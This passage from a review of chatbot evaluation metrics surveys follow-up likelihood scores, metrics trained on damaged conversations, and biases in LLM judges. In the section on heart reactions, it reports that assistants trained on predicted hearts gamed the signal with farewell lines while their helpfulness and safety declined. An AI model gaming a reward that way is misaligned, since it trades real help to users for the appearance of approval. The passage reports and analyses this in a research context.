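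Across eight qualities of single replies, the method's average correlation with human ratings was 0.239, compared with 0.147 for the researchers' own version of FED, a relative gain of 62.6%. The largest gains were for how engaging and how fluent a reply was. The correlation for relevance fell slightly, from 0.134 to 0.128, which is surprising for a method meant to capture how a reply fits its context.

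The size of C-PMI's gain over FED depends on which FED results it is compared with. Mehri and Eskenazi's published correlations for the same eight qualities average 0.221 for their best version of FED, so C-PMI improves on them by only about 8%. For fluency, FED's correlation was 0.224 in the original paper, 0.015 in Ren and colleagues' version and −0.134 in an earlier rerun that they cite. FED is so sensitive to how programmers prepare the text that it is hard to compare with other methods.

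C-PMI also takes about twice as long to compute as FED. Ren and colleagues tested it only on replies, so it is unknown how well it scores whole conversations.

### From scoring chatbots to training them

*Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) used the idea to train assistants. Its method, FLR, uses ten positive and ten negative follow-ups for each of three qualities: understanding, engagingness and following instructions. It averages the log-likelihoods within each set before subtracting one average from the other, so having more follow-ups for one quality than another would no longer put their scores on different scales.

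With Llama 3 8B simulating the user, FLR agreed with the human or GPT-4 preference between two replies in 66.4% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike FULL, it needed both positive and negative follow-ups. Agreement fell to 57.5% with only negative follow-ups and 54.7% with only positive ones. Subtracting one likelihood from the other probably helps because it cancels whatever makes every comment more or less likely after a particular reply. Training the model on replies ranked by FLR, without any human ratings, improved its performance on a common test of helpfulness. Most of these tests used single questions, so they provide little evidence about long conversations.

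FLR relies on an assistant model to react like a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced UserLM, reports that prompting assistants to play users works poorly and that models trained on users' messages do better. Consistent with this, Llama's agreement with preferences rose to 71.0% after the FLR researchers trained it on comments about replies, rewritten in the first person.

Newer work tests the guesses themselves. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) examines whether a model can write a user message that responds to the reply before it. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant predicts the user's next message, and GPT-4o mini rates from 0 to 1 how close the prediction is to the real one. A prediction such as "the user will ask for clarification" doesn't count, because it describes what the user will do instead of giving the user's words.

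In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) predicted heart reactions instead of using a list of follow-ups. Users of Meta's assistant can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict these hearts from the reply and up to ten turns of history. They then averaged its predictions over 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten versions of the assistant. The averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when real users tried those versions.

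Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of the confidence interval is about 0.8. This is much better than anything FED achieved, although the task is easier because averaging over thousands of replies removes most of the noise. The result also shows only that the model predicts hearts.

Han and colleagues next trained assistants to earn high predictions. The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts from real users, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Pushed too far, this training produced models that kept closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye tends to earn one. Mehri and Eskenazi had warned about this kind of gaming, but here the predictions were right about what users would click. The hearts themselves had become a worse sign of a good reply.

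### What real reactions reveal

Evaluators can avoid the guessing by reading users' actual replies, but these are hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They counted praise, complaints, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for more information as feedback. In the WildChat conversations, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

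Praise was also a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found users congratulating a model for complying with requests it should have refused. A metric that rewards thanks would reward those replies too. Automatic detection missed most feedback. GPT-4o mini, prompted with examples, found only 36% of the messages that contained it.

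Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, gave 26 language models the harder task of predicting a user's reaction without seeing it. The test cases came from a Chinese assistant made by Tencent, and most were replies in the middle of longer conversations. Half of the cases had pleased the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate, at 75.3%, but it identified 89.1% of the good cases and only 61.5% of the bad ones. All 26 models leaned towards predicting a satisfied user, and DeepSeek V3 identified just 11.6% of the bad cases. Many of the complaints were about long-winded or insensitive replies, which models may detect less readily than errors.

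Asking models to describe the user before predicting the reaction raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across five models. A smaller model that the researchers trained on about 17,000 real reactions reached 77.2%, two points above Opus 4.7. It was also more balanced, correctly identifying 72.4% of the bad cases and 82.1% of the good ones. That balance matters more than the small lead to an evaluator looking for failures.

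Whether a reaction is informative at all depends on what the user can see. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained agents on simulated customer service in the style of τ-bench. Agents normally earn a reward only if the whole task succeeds. The researchers added credit for each stretch of work between two user messages, according to how the user reacted:

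- +1 if the user confirmed something, ended the conversation satisfied or supplied a detail the agent had asked for
- 0 if the reaction was vague
- −1 if the user asked for clarification, challenged the solution or changed their mind

Averaged over nine sets of tasks, success rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller agent and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one. Almost all of the larger agent's gain came from the two sets about telephone faults, and its average gain over the other seven was about 0.4 points. A customer with a faulty phone changes a setting, looks at the screen and reports what happened, but a customer who has asked for a refund can't see whether the agent entered it correctly, so a polite "thanks" is weak evidence that it did. In a single training run with the smaller agent, the gain vanished when the researchers assigned the reactions at random or matched each one to the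 wrong stretch of conversation. The content and timing of the reactions therefore mattered, at least on tasks where users could observe the results.

The simulator that played the customers supplied a label for each reaction along with the message. With real people, a program would have to infer the label from the words. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model does this by scoring the assistant's attempt 100 if the user's reaction shows it was exactly right, 80 if acceptable, 20 if it needs adjusting and 0 if wrong. The model can also answer that the reaction is unclear. In a later version, it first decides, as a separate step, whether the message is a clear verdict, and only then gives a score.

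## Can a metric learn what a good conversation looks like without human ratings?

A trained metric learns from examples of good and bad conversations. Human ratings could identify these examples, but they are scarce. The FED dataset has ratings for only 124 conversations, far too few to train a text model. Many researchers therefore make the bad examples themselves. They assume that a conversation between two people is good, damage a copy of it, and train a model to score the original higher than the copy.

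### Damage on purpose

Suppose the woman in the dinner chat had asked a friend instead, and the friend had remembered the allergy and suggested a fruit salad for dessert. A program could replace that suggestion with a sentence about car insurance from another conversation, or shuffle the messages. Nobody has to rate the two versions, because we already know which one the program damaged.

Mesgar, Bücker and Gurevych (2019), in *Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels*, trained a model called S-DiCoh in this way. They made 20 damaged copies of each conversation and tried four kinds of damage separately:

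- shuffling all the messages
- moving one message to a different place
- replacing one message with a message from another conversation
- shuffling one speaker's messages and leaving the other speaker's in place

The model reads a conversation and produces one number. Training uses a formula called the margin ranking loss, which measures how far the model is from ranking a pair correctly:

loss = max(0, −(s_good − s_bad) + m)

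Here s_good is the score of the original, s_bad is the score of the damaged copy, and m is the margin by which the original should outscore the copy. Suppose m is 0.1, the original scores 0.62 and the copy 0.58. The loss is −0.04 + 0.1 = 0.06, and training adjusts the model to push the two scores further apart. If the copy had scored 0.70, the model would have ranked the pair wrongly, and the loss would be 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.18. Once the original leads by 0.1 or more, the loss is 0 and the pair no longer changes the model.

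The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so a score of 0.62 means only that the model ranks the conversation above one with 0.58, not that the conversation is fairly good.

On DailyDialog, the collection of short everyday conversations, S-DiCoh scored the original above a fully shuffled copy 94% of the time and above a copy with one replaced utterance 82% of the time. On telephone calls averaging 192 utterances, the figures were 96% for fully shuffled copies but only 54%, barely better than guessing, for copies with one replaced utterance. Mesgar and colleagues left the comparison with human rankings for later work, so these figures don't show whether S-DiCoh's scores match people's opinions.

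### A conversation as a network

S-DiCoh reads the messages one after another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *DynaEval*, instead treat the conversation as a network, so that the model can take account of who is responding to whom. Their metric works as follows:

1. A language model, RoBERTa, turns each message into a vector. A second component reads the vectors forwards and backwards, which adds information about the order of the messages.
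2. Each message becomes a node in a graph, connected to itself and to the messages up to a fixed distance before and after it. Each connection has a type that depends on who wrote each of the two messages and which came first. Two possible speakers at each end and two possible orders give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types, and a message's connection to itself is the ninth.
3. Each node collects information from its neighbours. The program multiplies each neighbour's vector by a weight and by a matrix (a table of numbers learned in training) that belongs to the type of connection. A user's earlier question can therefore affect a reply differently from something the chatbot said earlier. A second round spreads the information further.
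4. The program joins each message's new vector to its old one and averages the results over the whole conversation, a step known as pooling. A final layer turns the average into one score.

DynaEval still ends with an average, but each vector in it already contains information about other messages. The distance in step 2 affects how much. Zhang and colleagues set it to four messages for short conversations. In the dinner chat, the allergy is in the first message and the almond cake is in the sixth, so they are not directly connected, but information can travel between them in two rounds through the second message. For longer conversations, where topics change more often, the distance is two. At that distance, the graph alone cannot link the cake to the allergy, and only the reading in step 1 could.

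The researchers trained the metric on three collections of human conversations. They made altered copies by replacing one message with a message from another conversation or by shuffling one speaker's messages. They didn't shuffle all the messages because that makes the altered copy too easy to recognise.

### Good at the exercise, bad at the job

Zhang and colleagues tested both metrics on damaged conversations and then on the human ratings in the FED dataset. The ranges in the table cover the three conversation collections.

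| Test | S-DiCoh | DynaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the original to a copy with one replaced message | 67–84% | 85–94% |
| Prefers the original to a copy with one speaker shuffled | 85–90% | 90–99% |
| Spearman correlation with overall human ratings | −0.07 | 0.48 |

A model can apparently do well at its training task without learning what people value in a conversation. S-DiCoh was trained to distinguish real conversations from damaged ones and did so 67 to 90% of the time, but its scores were unrelated to people's overall ratings. Their correlations with ratings of ten individual qualities, from coherence to inquisitiveness, ranged from −0.10 to 0.06.

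One likely reason is that the exercise has easy solutions. A much simpler method, which averages the similarity in meaning between neighbouring messages, recognised shuffled copies in one of the collections 93% of the time. Similarity mostly reflects the topic, so a sentence about car insurance in a conversation about dessert is easy to spot. Chatbots seldom go off topic like that, and the almond cake example doesn't either.

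*SelF-Eval* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) made the exercise harder by scoring how much of a conversation had been damaged. The researchers replace i messages in a conversation of n exchanges and give the result a target score of (n − i) / n, so replacing four messages in a conversation of eight exchanges gives a target of 0.5. They acknowledge that quality may not fall linearly with the number of replacements, because three replaced messages could ruin a six-exchange conversation as thoroughly as five. The target also does not depend on what is wrong with a message. One bad reply in five exchanges gives a target of 0.8, whether the reply is a stray remark or a danger to a guest.

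SelF-Eval did much better than DynaEval on the exercise, but at best slightly better at matching human ratings. It sorted conversations into those with no replaced messages, one, or more than one with 93% accuracy, compared with 70% for DynaEval. In the same comparison, its correlation with overall ratings in the FED dataset was 0.44, against 0.43 for DynaEval. On DSTC9, a set of 2,200 chats between users and competing chatbots, SelF-Eval reached 0.17 and DynaEval 0.10, while the FED metric had reached 0.12.

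### Damage that resembles a chatbot's mistakes

If artificial mistakes are too crude, the obvious remedy is to make them more like real ones. Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *DEAM*, did this by changing the meaning of messages. They first convert each message into an Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose connections say, for example, who did what to whom. A program alters the graph, and a language model turns it back into sentences. There are four kinds of alteration:

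- Contradiction: a speaker who liked a television character later claims to hate him.
- Wrong reference: "he" becomes "they", or a different noun takes the place of a pronoun.
- Irrelevance: a concept from elsewhere in the same conversation replaces the right one, so a question about watching a programme becomes one about listening to it.
- Less engagement: the program deletes questions or details.

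DEAM is a RoBERTa model trained to distinguish altered conversations from the originals. Its score is the probability it assigns to a conversation being coherent.

Ghazarian and colleagues tested how much the type of damage matters by training the same RoBERTa model on the same human conversations, damaged in different ways. The model's correlations with overall FED ratings were 0.24 and 0.25 with the damage used by S-DiCoh and DynaEval, and 0.55 with DEAM's subtler damage. On DSTC9, the difference was much smaller, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.15 against 0.20. Models trained on the cruder damage performed at about chance on DEAM's examples, whereas DEAM also recognised the crude examples fairly well.

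Some of DEAM's success may come from traces left by converting text to a graph and back. For example, a sentence about how much people hated a basketball player came back as one in which he did the hating. If only the bad examples go through the conversion, as seems to be the case, a model can learn to look for such traces instead of incoherence. This can't be the whole explanation, because DEAM also recognised shuffled conversations, which have no such traces. The four alterations also miss some of what goes wrong in practice. In 50 poor conversations, the researchers found replies that made no sense, which none of the alterations imitates.

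In the same study, Ghazarian and colleagues retrained DynaEval on two other collections of conversations. Its correlation with overall FED ratings was then −0.40, so it tended to give higher scores to the conversations people liked less. They suggest that the cause was having fewer damaged copies per original. On the same FED conversations, the correlation was 0.48 in DynaEval's own paper and 0.55 in the retest by Yeh and colleagues. A developer who trains such a metric on new data therefore can't assume that the published correlation still applies.

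### Three qualities instead of one

A single score also doesn't show which qualities a conversation lacks. DynaEval's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of coherence and 0.33 with ratings of diversity, while the FED metric did better on diversity than on coherence. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022), some of whom also worked on DynaEval, therefore trained separate models for separate qualities and combined them in *FineD-Eval*.

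They first had to decide which qualities to cover. In the FED dataset, people's ratings of every pair of qualities were correlated, with values between 0.38 and 0.88. Raters who found a chatbot coherent usually also thought it understood the user (0.83), and those who thought it discussed topics in depth usually found it informative (0.84). The researchers grouped qualities with correlations of about 0.75 or more, which left six groups. They then kept qualities that correlated strongly with the overall rating, that raters agreed on, and that applied to every conversation. They dropped error recovery partly because raters had marked it "not applicable" in a quarter of cases. Coherence, likability and topic depth remained.

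Consistency dropped out because of its low rater agreement, yet it is the quality that the dinner chat lacks most obviously.

For each of the three qualities, a program collects good and bad examples by sorting existing human conversations with ready-made language models. Shuffling is the only way it damages the conversations.

| Quality | What the program measures | Good example | Bad example |
|---|---|---|---|
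| Coherence | Order of the messages | Original order | Shuffled |
| Coherence | Average relevance of answers to questions (0–1) | Above 0.99 | Below 0.85 |
| Likability | Average contradiction between neighbouring messages (0–1) | Below 0.20 | Above 0.40 |
| Likability | Messages with positive emotion | All | Fewer than two |
| Topic depth | Average degree to which one message follows from another, over all pairs (0–1) | Below 0.01 | Above 0.10 |

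The last row is based on the idea that people who explore a topic keep adding new information, while bored people write messages that follow from each other, such as a string of goodbyes. The repeated risotto in the dinner chat would barely affect this measure. Ten messages make 45 pairs, so even if the two risotto messages scored 1 and every other pair 0, the average would be 0.02. That falls between the two thresholds, so the program would not use the chat as an example of either kind. The contradiction measure compares only neighbouring messages, so it would not compare the allergy with the almond cake, which are five messages apart.

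The labels are rough in other ways too. In one of the paper's examples of a dislikable conversation, a shop assistant offers a skirt and then a blouse, and the customer politely declines both. In another, an employee asks for a day off to see the dentist and the manager finds someone to cover. This second conversation counts as dislikable because none of its messages has a positive emotion. The researchers chose the thresholds so that each group had enough conversations, not because people had confirmed that the groups differed in quality.

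One version of FineD-Eval trains a separate RoBERTa model for each of the three qualities and averages their scores. Each model learns from 100,000 pairs, using the margin ranking loss with a margin of 0.1. (The paper prints the loss formula without its minus sign, which would train the model to prefer the bad example. Given the results, this must be a misprint.) The other version trains a single RoBERTa model with three outputs on all three tasks at once.

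Although the labels were rough, each model did better than the measures used to choose its examples. In the FED dataset, answer relevance had a correlation of 0.30 with coherence ratings, while the trained coherence model reached 0.53. For topic depth, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.57. Mistakes in individual labels probably cancel out over many thousands of pairs.

The separate scores can also be informative. In one FED conversation, a chatbot explains that it eats only kebabs because its machinery turns the meat into energy. People rated the conversation 0.8 out of 1 for coherence, 0.3 for likability and 0.2 for depth. FineD-Eval gave it 0.61, 0.19 and 0.06, whereas DEAM gave it 0.99. However, this is only one conversation, chosen by the researchers. The margin ranking loss also doesn't put the three scores on a common scale, so it is risky for a developer to compare them to find a weak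 point.

### Whole conversations against averaged replies

Training a model on whole conversations is worthwhile only if it beats the simpler approach of scoring each reply and combining the scores. In the DynaEval study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the simpler approach with three reply-level metrics, taking the average, sum, maximum and product of each metric's reply scores. None of the twelve combinations had a correlation above 0.29 with overall FED ratings. The study did not test the minimum, which would let a single terrible reply decide the score.

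The FineD-Eval study has the broadest comparison, which includes two reply-level metrics, USL-H and D-score. Each combines several models that check qualities such as whether a reply is well formed and fits its context. The table gives average Spearman correlations over eight qualities for FED and DSTC9 and seven for Persona-Eval. Persona-Eval consists of 3,316 conversations, in which people talked to 28 versions of a chatbot or to each other.

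| Metric | What it scores | FED | DSTC9 | Persona-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USL-H | Replies, averaged | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| D-score | Replies, averaged | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| DynaEval | Whole conversation | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| DEAM | Whole conversation | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| FineD-Eval, coherence only | Whole conversation | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| FineD-Eval, three qualities | Whole conversation | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

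On FED, every conversation-level metric beat every averaged reply score. On the other two datasets, the advantage nearly disappeared. USL-H matched DEAM on DSTC9, D-score beat DEAM on Persona-Eval, and DynaEval did worse than D-score on both. FineD-Eval stayed ahead, but its correlations with human ratings were only about 0.2. If scores and ratings both roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means the metric puts about 57% of pairs of conversations in the same order as people do, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.62 corresponds to about 72%.

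On Persona-Eval, the coherence model alone did better than the three models combined. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues suggest that most of the qualities in that dataset relate to coherence, so the other two models only added irrelevant information.

They offer two explanations for the fall on DSTC9. First, its conversations average 28 messages, compared with 13 in FED, and models such as RoBERTa can read only a limited amount of text, so the program cuts off the rest. Second, the human ratings are noisy. Rater agreement was between 0.56 and 0.59 on DSTC9 and mostly above 0.8 on FED, and Persona-Eval has only one rater per conversation. Noise lowers every metric's correlation with the ratings, though it may not explain the whole fall.

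The cut-off text is probably only a small part of the explanation. Ma and colleagues found that only 13.6% of DSTC9 conversations exceed the 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) that RoBERTa can process. Cut-off text can't explain the Persona-Eval results, because its conversations have more messages than FED's but are shorter overall, averaging about 91 words against 114. Length could still matter on DSTC9 in another way. During training, the FineD-Eval program splits any conversation with more than ten messages into shorter pieces, so the model is trained only on conversations shorter than the ones it has to score.

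FED may also be unusually easy, because about a third of its conversations are between two people, and raters liked those best. The metrics were trained with human conversations as good examples, so a metric that detected only resemblance to human chat would already rank many FED conversations correctly. That ability would help much less on DSTC9, where every conversation is with a chatbot. No one seems to have tested this, but it would explain why results on FED carry over so badly. FineD-Eval has a further advantage on FED because the researchers used that dataset's ratings to choose the three qualities, so its results on the other two datasets are a fairer test.

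The contest that produced DSTC9 still checks metrics in much the same way. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes its twelfth edition, in which entrants built metrics for whole conversations covering up to ten qualities. The organisers compared the metrics by their Spearman correlation with human ratings on 120 test conversations. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.37. Every DSTC9 result in the table falls within that range, so a test of this size couldn't reliably separate the best of those metrics from the worst.

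### Language models as the source of labels

More recent work still learns from pairs of conversations but gets the labels from language models. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 pairs, mostly without artificial damage, in which two systems had responded to the same user. Five large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the better conversation in each pair, overall and on ten qualities. The team then trained a small scoring network on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model using these choices.

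If conversation B scores d higher than conversation A, the training method sets the probability that B is better to Φ(d / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 0.76. Along with the scores, the method estimates how often each of the five judges chooses the better conversation, so a judge that often disagrees with the others has less influence. It assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, so if all five preferred longer replies, it would treat longer replies as better.

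The researchers tested the result, MTDEval, on 600 conversations between students and chatbots, which five specialists had rated. Its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.52, while four of the five large models that had supplied the labels reached between 0.40 and 0.46. Its Pearson correlation was slightly lower than theirs, at 0.66 compared with 0.67 to 0.69. On MT-Bench, a widely used test with two-question conversations, its Spearman correlation was 0.55 and theirs were between 0.65 and 0.71. MTDEval's main advantage is that it takes less computation, because it needs one run of a fairly small model instead of five runs of large ones. Human opinion still plays some part, since the underlying language model had previously been trained to score replies by preference.

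### Learning only from good conversations

A metric can also be trained without bad examples. *TurnNat* (Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) scores the timing of spoken conversations, such as whether someone answers too late or interrupts. Its model is trained on 250 hours of natural conversations to predict who will be speaking over the next two seconds. The model divides those two seconds into four intervals, and each of the two speakers is either talking or silent in each interval, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The timing is unusual if the model assigned a low probability to the pattern that actually followed.

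The program calculates this improbability around every point where someone starts or stops speaking. It averages the values over all these points and over the worst quarter of them, then takes the mean of the two averages and reverses the sign so that higher is better. This gives a single bad moment more weight than plain averaging does, as a score for the dinner chat would need. For example, a clip with four values of 2, 2, 2 and 6 has an average of 3 and a worst quarter of 6, so it scores −4.5. A clip with four values of 3 has the same average but scores −3.

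Damaged conversations are used only for testing. The researchers made 1,000 pairs of clips, each 20 to 25 seconds long, by delaying an answer, starting it too early, removing it, inserting one where the first speaker would have continued, or adding too many signals such as "mm-hm". Three listeners judged each of 150 pairs to check that the damaged clips sound less natural, whereas S-DiCoh's damaged copies were just assumed to be worse. The metric distinguished natural from damaged clips across the different kinds of error. But the listeners' judgements were used only to validate the clips, and all the automatic tests used this artificial damage. S-DiCoh had also passed that kind of test before anyone compared its scores with people's ratings.

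## How well do language models judge a whole conversation?

S-DiCoh, DynaEval and FineD-Eval needed training on thousands of examples to score a conversation, whereas an instruction-following large language model needs only a prompt. The evaluator supplies the transcript, describes what to look for and asks for a judgment, so most of the design decisions concern the prompt.

### What the evaluator decides

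An LLM judge can rate the dinner chat alone (pointwise) or compare it with another chatbot's conversation (pairwise). Pairwise judging doesn't require a consistent rating standard, but the judge must read twice as much text, and its choice may depend on which conversation comes first.

The evaluator can ask the judge one overall question or give it a list of criteria. For the dinner chat, the criteria might be that every dish is safe for every guest and that no dish comes up twice. A judge can check both fairly easily, but a list covers only the problems the evaluator thought of. An overall question covers anything that might go wrong, but it leaves the judge to decide how much a repeated dish matters compared with an unsafe one.

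Many evaluators also ask for reasoning before the score, such as a summary of the conversation, and some use several judges. *MILE-RefHumEval* (Srun, Rastin and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining judges on 80 questions, each with two candidate answers. Seven models that judged independently and then took a majority vote matched the human choice on 51 questions. A system in which GPT-4.1 mini played several evaluators who discussed the answers also matched it on 51. When the seven models conferred, they matched it on 43 to 49, depending on speaking order, and needed about three times as many model calls as the independent judges. With 80 questions, chance could explain most of these differences. The questions were also single prompts, which are much easier to take in than a long conversation.

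### High correlations, missed errors

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, December 2023) was the first broad test of LLM judges on conversations. It tested 30 models on six datasets of single replies and six of whole conversations. ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 rated each conversation five times on a scale of 1 to 5 for coherence, engagingness, diversity, informativeness and overall quality, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

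The 28 open models followed instructions less reliably, so the researchers asked them yes-or-no questions and calculated the score from the probabilities of the two answers. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

Only one of the six whole-conversation datasets, FED, came with the human ratings the researchers needed. GPT-4 supplied all the labels for the other five, so most of the whole-conversation results measure how closely a model agrees with GPT-4. On FED, GPT-4's scores had a Pearson correlation with the human ratings of 0.74 for overall quality, 0.76 for coherence and 0.53 for diversity. ChatGPT reached 0.72 for overall quality. These results are better than those of the FED metric, and GPT-4 needed no tuning on the dataset. But FED is small, and other metrics have also scored well on it.

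The researchers then deliberately damaged good conversations and checked whether the scores dropped by more than a set threshold. The table gives the share of conversations whose scores dropped that much, with 200 conversations for each kind of damage.

| Damage | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages replaced | 73.0% | 49.0% | 7.5% |
| Messages shuffled | 53.5% | 44.0% | 15.5% |
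| Speaker contradicts themselves | 7.5% | 36.5% | 53.5% |
| Messages duplicated | 9.5% | 23.0% | 66.5% |
| Speaker repeats the other speaker | 9.0% | 28.5% | 44.5% |
| Content removed | 4.0% | 35.5% | 23.0% |

Of the three, ChatGPT agreed best with the human ratings, yet it reacted to duplicated messages less than one time in ten. A judge like this would probably have missed the second mushroom risotto. A judge can therefore agree well with people on average and still miss a particular error.

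The test made contradictions and repetition hard for the judges to catch, because the researchers checked only the engagingness score, and a speaker who contradicts themselves can still be engaging. The comparison between models is also rough. ChatGPT's scores were averaged ratings and Llama's were probabilities, so the same threshold may not be equally strict for both. The researchers did not test GPT-4. All these models are long out of date, and the leading models of 2026 can find much subtler errors.

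Combining judges helped somewhat. The average score of three open models agreed with the labels about as well as ChatGPT's scores did on whole conversations (0.643 against 0.644), but less well on single replies (0.50 against 0.55). Most of the whole-conversation labels again came from GPT-4.

### Half an hour with a stranger

Judging is harder when the conversations are long and nothing in them has obviously gone wrong. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) uses CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. Participants then answered survey questions about how the conversation went and how much they enjoyed it. The researchers combined the answers into a success score from 0 to 1 for each of 1,636 conversations.

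Four open models, each with at most about 30 billion parameters, then rated each conversation from 0 to 10. Three could take either the recording or the transcript as input, while Qwen3.5-27B took only the transcript. The researchers tried several prompts, some asking for a summary or answers to survey questions before the score. They reported the best prompt for each model and type of input, so the results slightly overstate the models' performance.

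Phi-4 Multimodal had the highest Spearman correlation with the participants' scores, at 0.32. It took the audio recordings as input and summarised them before scoring. This correlation corresponds to putting about 61% of pairs in the right order.

To compare pointwise and pairwise judging, the researchers built two sets of pairs. The extreme pairs match each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful. The general set has 1,000 pairs of conversations whose success scores differ by more than 0.1. In the table, "separate" means the judge rated the conversations one at a time and the higher score won, and "together" means it compared them directly.

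| Judge | Correlation | General pairs, separate | General pairs, together | Extreme pairs, separate | Extreme pairs, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer transcript | – | 61.3% | 61.3% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal, audio | 0.32 | 66.3% | 50.0% | 93.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 0.28 | 62.8% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 0.24 | 66.4% | 52.2% | 94.3% | 55.0% |
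| Qwen3-Omni-30B, transcript | 0.24 | 59.8% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 80.0% |

Always picking the longer transcript gives the right answer for 83.2% of the extreme pairs and 61.3% of the general ones, probably because people who enjoy a conversation carry on after the required 25 minutes. The best judges beat this rule by about ten percentage points on the extreme pairs, but those 3,185 pairs all draw on the same 35 unsuccessful conversations, so each percentage has a standard error of around four points. On the general pairs, the best judge beats the rule by about five points. Züfle and colleagues did not test how much of the judges' accuracy came from length.

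The 50.0% results for Phi-4 are a sign of position bias. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. The researchers showed each extreme pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first conversation is right exactly half the time. Phi-4 could tell good conversations from bad ones, since it got 93.6% of the extreme pairs right when it rated each conversation separately. Testing both orders exposes the bias, whereas randomising the order would have made a biased judge look like a weak one.

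The correlation of 0.32 is probably low partly because the models were modest and partly because 1,510 of the 1,636 conversations fall in the middle category, where the differences are small. With the same prompt, Phi-4's accuracy fell from 93.6% on the extreme pairs to 66.3% on the general ones. The participants also knew things that no recording contains, such as whether they had been hiding their boredom. In Svikhnushina and Pu's study, human readers' ratings also had a correlation of only 0.32 with participants' ratings. CANDOR has no comparable figure for outside listeners, so we can't tell how close the judges came to what a careful person could do.

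### Calls that should be short

The same study included 200 task-oriented phone calls. A caller had to book a flight for two people or change one passenger's booking, and spoke either to a human agent or to a voice system from Google, OpenAI, xAI or Inworld. For each of 40 tasks, the researchers recorded one call with each of the five agents. An average of four people then compared the calls in pairs, judging which agent had handled the task better and which sounded more human. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority.

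| Judge | Task | Sounding human |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the shorter call | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal, audio | 49.5% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | 38.4% | 37.9% |
| One person compared with the others | 84.2% | 86.7% |

No judge beat the duration rule on task success. Phi-4 beat it at recognising which agent sounded human, but the margin could be due to chance. Qwen2.5's 64.7% is also less reliable than it looks, because it is the average of two results 17 points apart, one for each of the speech recognition programs that transcribed the calls.

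When a call has a task to complete, a longer call is usually worse. Always choosing the longer conversation would have worked well on CANDOR, but here it would have been right about the task in only 35% of pairs. Qwen3-Omni's 38.4% is close to that, though the study doesn't establish that length drove its choices. Reports of a judge's accuracy should therefore also give the accuracy of choosing by length alone, taking the longer or the shorter conversation, whichever works better for that kind of conversation.

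The calls are a fairer test than CANDOR in one way. Outside listeners agreed with each other about the task 84% of the time, so the recordings evidently contained the information needed for a good verdict.

### Putting judges on one scale

Different judges also use the same scale differently. Qwen2.5's scores for the CANDOR transcripts had a correlation of 0.24 with the participants' scores but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.07. Qwen2.5's scores were consistently too low, which reduces alpha. A 7 from one judge may therefore mean something different from a 7 from another, which makes it hard to compare studies that used different judges.

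Züfle and colleagues recommend that each new judge first score a fixed set of 32 CANDOR conversations, the anchor set. A simple formula then gives its scores the same mean and spread as the participants' scores on that set:

calibrated score = human mean + human spread × (raw score − judge mean) / judge spread

Suppose a judge's scores for the anchor set have a mean of 5 and a spread (standard deviation) of 2, and the human scores have a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.1. A raw score of 7 is one spread above the judge's mean, so it becomes 0.8 + 0.1 × (7 − 5) / 2 = 0.9. The formula simplifies to the line 0.55 + 0.05 × raw score, so a raw 10 would become 1.05, which is above the top of the human scale.

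The line slopes upwards, so calibration keeps the conversations in the same order and leaves the judge's correlation at 0.32. The calibrated 0.9 is misleading as a prediction. At that correlation, conversations that score one standard deviation above the judge's mean tend to be only about a third of a standard deviation above the human mean, so the best guess of the participants' rating is about 0.83.

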